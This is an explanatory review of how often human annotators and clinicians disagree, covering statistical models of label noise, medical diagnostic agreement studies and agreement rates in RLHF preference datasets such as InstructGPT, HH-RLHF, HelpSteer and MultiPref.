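An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how well each item separates good annotators from bad ones and how easily a guess would succeed. Preference data probably need a correction for difficulty too, since complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than others (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026). But a model with an easiness score can't correct a mistake that most annotators make. If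 they believe a false claim in a fluent answer, the model will rate the item as easy and treat the wrong label as certain.

### Choosing what to re-read, and whether to discuss it

Trials often save money by having the local doctor judge every patient and sending only the suspected events to a central assessor. Kahan and colleagues advise against this. A patient counts as having had the event only if both doctors say so, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose the central assessor misclassifies 5% of events and 5% of non-events, while the local doctor misses 20% of events and raises false alarms in 10% of non-events. If their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, but the false-negative rate is 0.20 + 0.05 - 0.20 × 0.05 = 24%. The measured difference between treatment groups is then about 76% of the true difference, compared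 with 90% if the central assessor had judged every patient.

The practice also oddly assumes that local doctors are reliable only when they report no event. It works about as well as full central review only when local doctors miss very few events. Kahan and colleagues suggest that if a trial must economise, local doctors should forward every case they can't definitely rule out. An AI company would make the same mistake if it gave a second review only to answers that an annotator had flagged as harmful, because it would never recheck the harmful answers that annotators missed.

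When several assessors review a case, they can vote independently or discuss it first. Discussion can correct oversights, but it may also make their votes more alike, especially if one confident member leads the rest. Kahan and colleagues simulated both effects, starting from assessors with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.50. Discussion did worse than independent voting when it raised individual error rates, or when it left them unchanged but made the votes more correlated. A large rise in correlation could also outweigh a small improvement in accuracy. For example, in the distribution behind the earlier table, a discussion that lowers each assessor's error rate from 20% to 19% but raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.90 increases the error of the final vote from 18.4% to 18.9%.

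These results concern groups that vote after talking. Kahan and colleagues treated how often discussion improves accuracy as an input to the simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real discussions do.

### The same arithmetic for preferences

An annotator who clicks the wrong answer at random does so in both directions. If the flip rate is e, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both e, and the trial formula becomes:

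recorded preference gap = true preference gap × (1 - 2e)

If 80% of people truly prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, the gap is 60 points. With a flip rate (e) of 16%, the recorded gap is 41 points, a split of about 70 to 30, and the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.87. To detect a slight preference with the same confidence as without flips, a developer would need about 2.2 times as many labels, since the number required grows with 1 / (1 - 2e)².

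As long as e stays below 50%, random flips shrink the winner's lead without changing which answer wins. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can change the winner. If 55% of people would prefer a short, accurate answer on reflection, but 16% of those people click the long one because it looks thorough, and nobody errs the other way, the long answer wins by 54 to 46. More labels from the same kind of annotator would only make the wrong result look more certain.

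The flip rate in preference data is hard to know. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, at about 39%. If all of these were random flips, a true gap of 60 points would be measured as about 13. But some of these labels may reflect uncommon tastes, so the flip rate may be much lower.

Suppose two annotators label every pair, each with a 16% error rate, the rate that would explain the 73% agreement discussed earlier. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 27% of pairs. A developer could have a third annotator or an adjudicator settle these disagreements. Neither would see the 2.6% of pairs on which both annotators made the same mistake (0.16 × 0.16), so those errors would stay in the data. A third annotator with the same error rate would also get 16% of the disagreements wrong,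 which adds errors on another 4.3% of all pairs.

| Procedure | Wrong labels if errors are independent | Wrong labels if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 16% | 16% |
| Third annotator breaks ties | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| Adjudicator who errs on 10% of disagreements | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Perfect adjudicator of disagreements | 2.6% | 9.3% |

When the annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the perfect adjudicator leaves more than three times as many wrong labels as when the errors are independent. But the annotators also agree on 87% of pairs instead of 73%, so a developer who watched only the agreement rate would think the data had improved. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed pairs would expose the problem, because about 11% of their labels are wrong, compared with about 3.5% when errors are independent.

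### A consistent minority

Every calculation so far assumes that each item has one true answer. Ghafouri and colleagues list this among the hidden assumptions of RLHF, where combining the labels of annotators who disagree is supposed to recover a true signal. The assumption is reasonable for diagnosing a tumour, but it may be false for choosing between a blunt reply and a kind one. If it is false, the models treat differences in annotators' values as differences in their skill.

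Suppose four annotators always prefer concise answers to detailed ones, a fifth always prefers the detailed ones, and none of them makes a mistake. The Dawid-Skene model fits these labels best by assigning the four an accuracy of 100% and the fifth an accuracy of 0%. The fifth annotator's vote for an answer then counts as evidence against it. If the fifth annotator instead disagrees with the others only on questions of tone, which make up 20% of the pairs, their fitted accuracy is 80% and they are outvoted on every question of tone. A majority vote would also overrule them on tone, but it would not treat them as unreliable and give their other labels less weight.

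Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make this inversion an explicit part of their method. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value for each annotator:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-trust × (rA - rB)))

Positive trust means the annotator's choices follow the shared scores, zero means they are random, and negative trust means they go against the scores, so training reverses those choices. The method is meant for saboteurs and works well against simulated ones. In one robot-control task, replacing a random annotator with a consistently hostile one improved the result when labels were few, because a hostile label becomes useful once reversed.

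The labels alone can't show which annotators are adversarial, because the formula predicts exactly the same choices if every score and every trust value changes sign. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every annotator and equal scores for every option, so the larger group determines the direction. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, their method found the right direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the starting scores were large and random. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, it found the right direction in none. The researchers had chosen the true reward in advance, so in their simulations "reliable" didn't depend on how many annotators agreed. Matters of taste have no such reward to check against, so "reliable" ends up meaning that an annotator agrees with most of the others.

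Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to real preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They fitted a three-way Dawid-Skene model (first answer, second answer or tie) to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset, and to 11,824 comparisons in HelpSteer2. They assume that each comparison has a latent true preference, but say they intend this only as a way to combine conflicting labels, not as a single objectively correct answer. That describes the aim fairly, but the equations are the same under either interpretation, and the model still estimates high error rates for an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others.

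The average annotator's estimated accuracy was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, where guessing among three labels would give 0.33. The share of comparisons labelled as ties rose from about 12% under a plain average to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. The method drops ties from training and gives more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Dropping ties removes many pairs whose responses were about equally good, and probably also some on which two groups held strong, opposing views.

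Models trained this way usually did better on two standard tests. With one 8-billion-parameter model and a common training method, the win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Discarding the comparisons annotators felt least confident about raised it to 45.2%, so about half of the gain was possible without estimating anyone's reliability. In a few of the other combinations, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator. The improvement on that dataset suggests that some of the benefit comes from favouring clear-cut pairs rather than from identifying careful annotators. Because the tests reduce quality to a single win rate, they can't show whether people with minority tastes got a worse model.

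*RE-PO* (2025) reports a similar split in MultiPref, with most annotators highly reliable and a smaller group, which the paper calls noisy, given less weight. Some of that group surely were noisy, but a low score may reflect unusual taste or too few labels rather than carelessness. Huang and colleagues traced most of their own lowest scores to annotators who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

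### Separating competence from preference

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference. A common extension multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a number, β, that represents each annotator's expertise or care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a parameter to measure commitment, from 1 for an ideal annotator to 0 for one who labels at random. With a score gap of 1, an annotator with a β of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, compared with 56% for one with a β of 0.25.

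This allows annotators to differ in competence but still gives them all the same preferences. Giving each annotator their own scores as well as their own β would let preferences differ too, but it would make competence hard to distinguish from strength of preference. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the score gap, so a β of 0.25 with a gap of 4 predicts the same choices as a β of 1 with a gap of 1. An expert with almost no preference between blunt and kind replies will therefore make the same near-random choices as a careless annotator with a strong preference. To tell them apart, a developer needs information from outside the comparisons, such as some pairs in which one answer contains a checkable error. An annotator who does well on those pairs and is inconsistent only about tone is probably competent but indifferent to tone.

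Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a model for a medical setting where outside information exists. When a doctor rejects a treatment that an AI system recommends, the rejection is a kind of preference label. In their hypothetical example, the system recommends a heart failure drug that guidelines support, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors override it because they have never started a patient on the drug and don't trust themselves to do it. A system trained on the doctors' choices as plain preferences would stop recommending a correct treatment, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

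The model makes β rise with a doctor's skill in the relevant area, so that unskilled doctors' choices get less weight. This alone can't explain the example, in which 70% of doctors chose the worse option, because as long as β is positive, low skill only moves choices toward 50:50. The framework therefore also sorts overrides by cause. If the doctor has information about the patient that the system lacks, the override should change the system's representation of the patient. A genuine clinical disagreement should change the reward model, and a lack of skill should change only the estimate of that doctor's skill. Doctors don't record the cause, so the system has to infer it from patterns in their behaviour.

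Singh and colleagues work at a company that deploys such a system, and they have not yet published results. They argue that the inference might succeed because the system later receives data on what happened to the patient. If patients whose doctors accepted the drug stay out of hospital more often than similar patients whose doctors declined it, that is evidence that the overrides came from a lack of skill and not from better judgment. There is no comparable outcome to check when a person chooses the kinder of two accurate replies to a hopeless business plan.

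## How often clinicians disagree, about patients and about AI answers

Doctors use the same training to evaluate AI answers about health as they do to diagnose patients. If they agree about patients but not about AI answers, the difference may come from the question researchers ask them. Studies have examined agreement on both tasks, but with different doctors and different measures.

### Breast biopsies and retinal photographs

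Breast tissue under a microscope varies continuously from harmless to malignant, but pathologists must sort it into categories. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, used four: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. They recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states, and each read 60 biopsies from a set of 240, one slide per biopsy. Three leading specialists set the reference standard by diagnosing all 240 cases separately, then meeting to resolve their disagreements.

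| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists matched the reference on 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. They would probably do better in ordinary work, because atypia makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, compared with 30% of the test. In a real case they could also look at more slides, order further stains or ask a colleague.

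Pathologists can agree even less with each other than with the specialists' reference diagnosis. On one slide the specialists had diagnosed as atypia, 13 of 27 pathologists chose atypia, 9 chose benign and 5 chose DCIS. So 48% agreed with the specialists, but two pathologists picked at random from the 27 would agree with each other only 35% of the time.

CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reported that many pathologists objected to the suggestion that a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. They had a point, since the three specialists were unanimous on only 75% of the cases before they met, and their own first diagnoses matched the final reference on only 80% of the atypia readings. Elmore and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the specialists' categories predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do.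 Still, some of the disagreements were plainly errors. In one case, two of the three specialists missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, so a majority vote would have missed it too, but the panel confirmed the cancer when it met.

Pathologists often disagree with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies twice, six months apart. They repeated their first diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases. These figures are close to the 96%, 84% and 48% in the table, although the two studies had different designs. Much of the disagreement about atypia may therefore come from borderline slides that the same pathologist diagnoses differently on different days. If so, replacing one pathologist with another would not help much.

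The pathologists had some idea of when they were likely to disagree with the reference. They matched it on 81% of the cases they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder. Experience made a smaller difference. Those who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read 20 or more.

When most patients are healthy, overall agreement can hide how much doctors disagree about the sick ones. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues asked three Polish retina specialists to grade 670 eyes for diabetic retinopathy on the five-grade scale (*Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, 2022). All three agreed on 58% of the eyes, but nearly all of those eyes were healthy. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, all three had agreed on the grade for only two. They agreed much more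 often on whether to refer a patient, the most important decision in screening, and were unanimous for 309 of 335 patients.

For four patients, the three specialists and a commercial AI system each gave a different grade. Two had scars from earlier laser treatment, which the specialists had no clear rule for grading. For the other two, Grzybowski and colleagues found no explanation except human fallibility, since the damage was visible in several places and someone had still graded each patient as healthy.

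### Psychiatric diagnosis and written criteria

Psychiatrists have no slide or photograph to re-examine, and they rely heavily on written criteria. The main American set is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes how researchers tested proposed criteria for the fifth edition at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, and then completed a computerised symptom checklist. Neither knew the other's diagnosis.

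Kappa varied widely among the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a precise estimate. It was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major depression. Fourteen diagnoses reached at least 0.40. Three fell below 0.20, and the lowest was non-suicidal self-injury at −0.03. Only about 3% of patients at that clinic had this diagnosis, and kappa tends to be lower for rare labels.

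Clinicians using the same criteria also agreed more at some sites than at others. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. For mild neurocognitive disorder, it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Both the patients and the clinicians differed between sites, so the figures can't show which caused the difference in agreement.

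The low figure for depression surprised many people because its criteria had not changed from the previous edition. The field-trial researchers suggest that the figure was low because some patients had several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression and alcohol use disorder in the same patient, while another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms. The two would agree about PTSD and disagree about depression, even if they had noticed the same things. Patients may also tell a second interviewer something they didn't tell the first.

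More structured interviews can increase agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people completed a computer-guided interview twice, and kappa for major depression was 0.77. This result isn't directly comparable with those of the field trials, which used ordinary interviews and did not exclude patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms. Structure also doesn't guarantee high agreement. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* reports kappas of only 0.44 to 0.52 for attention and conduct problems in preschool children.

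A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid, meaning that clinicians agree on who has it although it doesn't pick out a real disorder. In the field-trial report's example, two doctors with thermometers will nearly always agree on who has a fever, but fever has many causes, so patients with a fever may have different diseases. To check whether a diagnosis is valid, psychiatrists look for evidence outside the diagnostic criteria, such as whether the patients have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment or have relatives with the same disorder.

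A rubric for preference comparisons has the same limitation. If the rubric were to choose whichever answer cites more sources, annotators would agree almost perfectly, even when the sources were irrelevant to the question.

### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Disagreement between annotators also affects the models trained on their labels. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 consultants (senior doctors) at a Glasgow hospital, who had each graded the same 60 intensive-care records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave six values for one hour, such as heart rate and the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The study reports a kappa of 0.383 for their grades.

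The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the least similar pair agreed no more often than expected by chance. A model trained on only 60 examples can magnify small differences in the labels, so the consultants may have disagreed less than their models did.

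Some of the consultants were consistent but followed different rules. Models could reproduce two consultants' labels well, which suggests that each consultant applied a stable rule. But one put 3% of the records in the middle grade and 10% in the most severe, while the other put 37% in the middle grade and 2% in the most severe. Kappa between the two consultants' models was 0.27.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also wanted to test the common practice of letting the most senior expert settle disagreements, but the data were anonymous, so they didn't know who was senior. Instead they checked whether the consultants whose labels were easiest to reproduce also had the models that best predicted which Bern patients would die and which would leave the unit alive. The correlation was 0.51, and they concluded that there may not always be a "super expert".

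That conclusion may be right, but this test provides little evidence either way. Labels that follow a simple rule are easy to reproduce, whether or not the consultant who gave them is senior or skilled. With only 11 consultants, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.85. When the researchers repeated the test with five hours of data per patient, they got a correlation of either 0.64 or −0.51, depending on how they converted the grades into predictions.

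Their finding about majority votes also needs careful interpretation. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A model trained on a vote among only the consultants with the most reproducible labels scored 0.438. But the test counted a prediction as correct only if it was A for a patient who soon left alive or E for one who soon died. A vote on a five-grade scale tends to produce a middle grade, which the test could never count as correct. In the five-hour test, the selective vote had a clear advantage under strict cut-offs but only a slight one under looser cut-offs.

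### Physicians grading AI answers

Physicians agree fairly well about AI answers when they check facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to medical study questions as correct or incorrect. They worked alone, could see a reference answer, and could abstain. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, each with five AI answers, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.612.

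The same physicians also rated each question's difficulty on a three-point scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.208. Since the physicians and questions were the same, the lower agreement must come from what the physicians had to judge or from the help they had in judging it. They could check correctness against a reference answer but had nothing comparable for difficulty, which may also depend on a physician's specialty.

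OpenAI's HealthBench is a much larger test in which physicians judge whether AI answers to health questions meet written criteria, such as seeking missing context or advising emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could have arisen by chance, because 77% of all judgments were "yes" and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time. Pairs of physicians actually disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.38 over all the criteria together. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, which is lower than their data imply, presumably because OpenAI calculated it differently.

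Little of this disagreement came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explained another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise, but some of it reflects real differences in quality that the physicians agreed on. For yes-or-no labels, the variance from disagreement is half the disagreement rate. Here that variance is 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up about 60% of the variation. A developer couldn't remove much of it by dismissing a few bad graders.

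Missing information made disagreement more likely. In a separate process, a group had tagged some prompts as ambiguous or lacking context, and the odds that physicians would disagree were about 2.5 times as high on these as on prompts with no uncertainty. For example, if physicians disagreed 20% of the time on prompts with no uncertainty, they would disagree about 39% of the time on the tagged ones. Physicians didn't disagree more on prompts where medicine has no settled answer. Perhaps they can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but make different assumptions about a missing age or medical history. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

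Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict well which cases the physicians would disagree about. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They cite a study of retinal photographs in which the figure was 78%. A developer who wants to send only the disputed AI answers to an adjudicator will therefore probably have to pay for at least two labels on every answer first.

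OpenAI has since released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored higher on it than doctors who had unlimited time and web access. This result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often physicians agree about the same answers.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

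The lowest agreement comes from the study by Jafari and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its negative alpha. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists rated every answer on eight criteria, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, using five-point scales with a written description of every point. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising and discussing the scales together. They didn't know which model had written which answer.

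The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556. The ICCs may be low partly because the answers were too similar. The average ratings for severity of harm were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable harm.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists' ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.598 points away from the mean rating for the same answer, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The researchers emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but answers about hallucinations produced slightly more, at 0.602. The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries most when GPT-5 had written the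 answer, so agreement measured on one model's answers may not hold for the next model.

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was usually satisfied if there was nothing. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive people away. Psychiatrist C stressed that users come from different cultures and circumstances that the AI can't see. Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical philosophy and that adjudication would force at least one of them to abandon theirs.

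The best evidence for this view is the boundaries criterion. C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those that A gave a 4. Careless mistakes don't produce such a consistent pattern. C explained that to score high, an answer had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

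But the written scale contributed to this disagreement. On that scale, a 2 has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. The scale has no rule for scoring an answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends professional care. C seems to have given more weight to the missing disclaimer, and A to the recommendation. A better scale could include a separate item for whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and the psychiatrists would surely agree on that. They might still disagree about whether it *should* state this, which is a real difference in values, but a much narrower one than their scores suggest.

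The harm ratings fit the theory of three philosophies poorly. High scores on the scale mean less harm, so C, whose scores were 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, rated the answers as safer than the other two psychiatrists did. B, who cared most about engagement, rated them as the most harmful. Jafari and colleagues misread C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm, which would match C's strictness elsewhere.

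Other remarks in the interviews suggest that some disagreement comes from missing information. B said that rating an answer meant imagining who would receive it, and that another psychiatrist might imagine someone else. A short description of the user might remove that source of disagreement.

The study also had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't separate the philosophy from the person. Another psychiatrist who put safety first might have scored the answers differently from A. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own scores. The interviews came after the ratings, and the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be tidier than their reasons at the time. The researchers predict that adjudication would fail, but they never tested this by asking the three to discuss their disagreements. They say that other panels need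 to repeat the study before anyone draws broad conclusions. The data show that the disagreement was systematic, and the interviews make it likely that values caused some of it. Neither shows how much disagreement would remain if the psychiatrists had a clearer scale, fuller information and a chance to discuss their scores.

### The same professions on both kinds of judgment

The figures below are only roughly comparable because kappa, alpha and the ICC all depend on the mix of cases. The pathologists' kappa, calculated from the published counts, measures their agreement with the specialists, not with each other.

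| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | Breast biopsies | kappa 0.66 |
| Mental health clinicians | Whether a patient has PTSD | kappa 0.67 |
| Mental health clinicians | Whether a patient has major depression | kappa 0.28 |
| Intensive-care consultants | How ill a patient is | kappa 0.38 |
| Physicians | Whether an AI answer is correct | kappa 0.61 |
| Physicians | Whether an AI answer meets a criterion | kappa about 0.38 |
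| Physicians | How difficult a medical question is | alpha 0.21 |
| Psychiatrists | Quality and safety of AI answers | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

Clinicians sometimes agree about AI answers as much as they do about patients. Physicians checking AI answers against a reference agreed about as well as pathologists reading biopsies, and psychiatrists rating AI answers agreed about as poorly as mental health clinicians diagnosing depression. Agreement seems to depend more on whether the question has a definite answer that the annotator can check than on whether it concerns a patient or an AI answer. A preference comparison usually asks which answer is better overall, which is closer to the questions in the lower half of the table. Agreement as low as in those studies would not by itself show that the annotators were careless or unqualified.

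None of these studies changed one thing at a time, so they can suggest causes but not establish them. Prompts that lack context may also be harder in other ways. A reference answer may raise agreement by helping physicians find the truth or simply by leading them all to the same opinion. To test whether missing context causes disagreement, researchers could show one group of physicians the original prompt and another group the same prompt with the user's age and medical history added. For the three psychiatrists, they could state whether a 4 requires an explicit disclaimer, then ask A and C to rescore the 163 answers that one had given a 4 and the other a 2.

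## How often annotators disagree in preference datasets

In the best-known early studies, two people choosing the better of two AI outputs agreed roughly 63% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of these figures compare annotators with each other, and others compare annotators with the researchers who hired them. Reported agreement is much higher for several newer datasets, but those figures exclude the judgments that differed most.

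### The first datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers paid annotators to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. On summaries from one model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest.

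Most comparisons had only one annotator because the team wanted to collect as many comparisons as possible. When three people labelled the same pair, their majority vote matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. We would expect nearly the same gain if everyone, including the researchers, picked the more popular summary 83% of the time. Two people would then agree on 72% of pairs, and a three-way vote would match a researcher on 78%. The other 17% of choices could be mistakes or minority preferences, so the gain doesn't show that voting corrected mistakes. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice more, or somebody may have given way.

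*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how well they agreed with its researchers in a screening test. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Selecting people for agreement had no visible benefit, although the two groups may have judged different material. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at once, and most comparisons came from only one contractor because of cost, so one person's taste could decide as many as 36 comparisons for a single prompt.

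Anthropic's first large dataset had the lowest agreement of the three. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of these comparisons, they agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with about 0.45 for InstructGPT's contractors.

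Anthropic did not try to make the crowd workers agree with its researchers. It chose them for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that this suited Anthropic's purpose of gathering varied human judgments as evidence. But some choices were clearly errors. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, and nobody expected them to do much fact-checking. Anthropic kept one judgment per comparison and dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

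### Agreement after filtering

In NVIDIA's original *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), one annotator rated each response for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, after taking a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. In the next version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart on a five-point scale.

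In the first batches of HelpSteer2, the quadratic weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.465. NVIDIA and its contractor then clarified the guidelines, checked every annotation at least twice, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings for each response. Kappa rose to 0.706. It reached 0.791 after they dropped responses whose ratings still differed by more than two points, by which point they had excluded about half of all annotations. The clearer guidelines probably explain some of the increase, but all these changes were made together, and several of them raise kappa by removing ratings that disagree.

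The same project collected direct comparisons, on the scale from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, turned the three to five scores for each pair into one label by averaging the three most similar and rounding the result. Scores of −3, 2, 2 and 3 become a 2, which doesn't reflect the view of the annotator who thought the first answer much better. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest scores spanned more than two points, then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second.

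We can learn very little about the annotators from the final kappa. If three people scored every pair at random and the developer kept only pairs whose scores spanned two points or less, the remaining scores would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. The rejection rate and the raw kappa do show that NVIDIA's annotators were not guessing. The filter would reject 72% of the randomly scored pairs, compared with 10% of the real ones.

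Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same filter for HelpSteer3 and report, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a weighted kappa of 0.890 for its 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 people labelled the pairs, including science graduates and software engineers. Wang and colleagues attribute the high kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers, though removing outliers may account for most of it. The scores also differed by contractor. Annotators from one firm mostly rated one answer "better", while scores for the multilingual pairs, which another firm handled, clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

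### Unfiltered comparisons

HelpSteer2 originally included only combined ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual judgments, including those for pairs that NVIDIA had discarded. They did the same for MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Without filtering, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Even after excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, annotators favoured different answers on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

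In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) calculated that the two experts on each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a third possible answer. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other, the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Most of the 9.2% could arise even if expert and popular judgment did not differ. Suppose that in both groups 67% of people would choose one answer, 15% the other and 18% a tie. Two people would then disagree about half the time, as the experts did, and when both groups were unanimous, they would name opposite winners on about 8% of pairs. This is only a rough check, because real pairs vary in how divisive they are. Splitting a single group at random and counting how often its halves disagree would be a better one.

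Many individual labels can change without affecting a summary of them. Jha ranked MultiPref's six AI models by how often each won, and expert and crowd labels gave the same ranking. Jha estimates that if there were ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its training labels are reliable.

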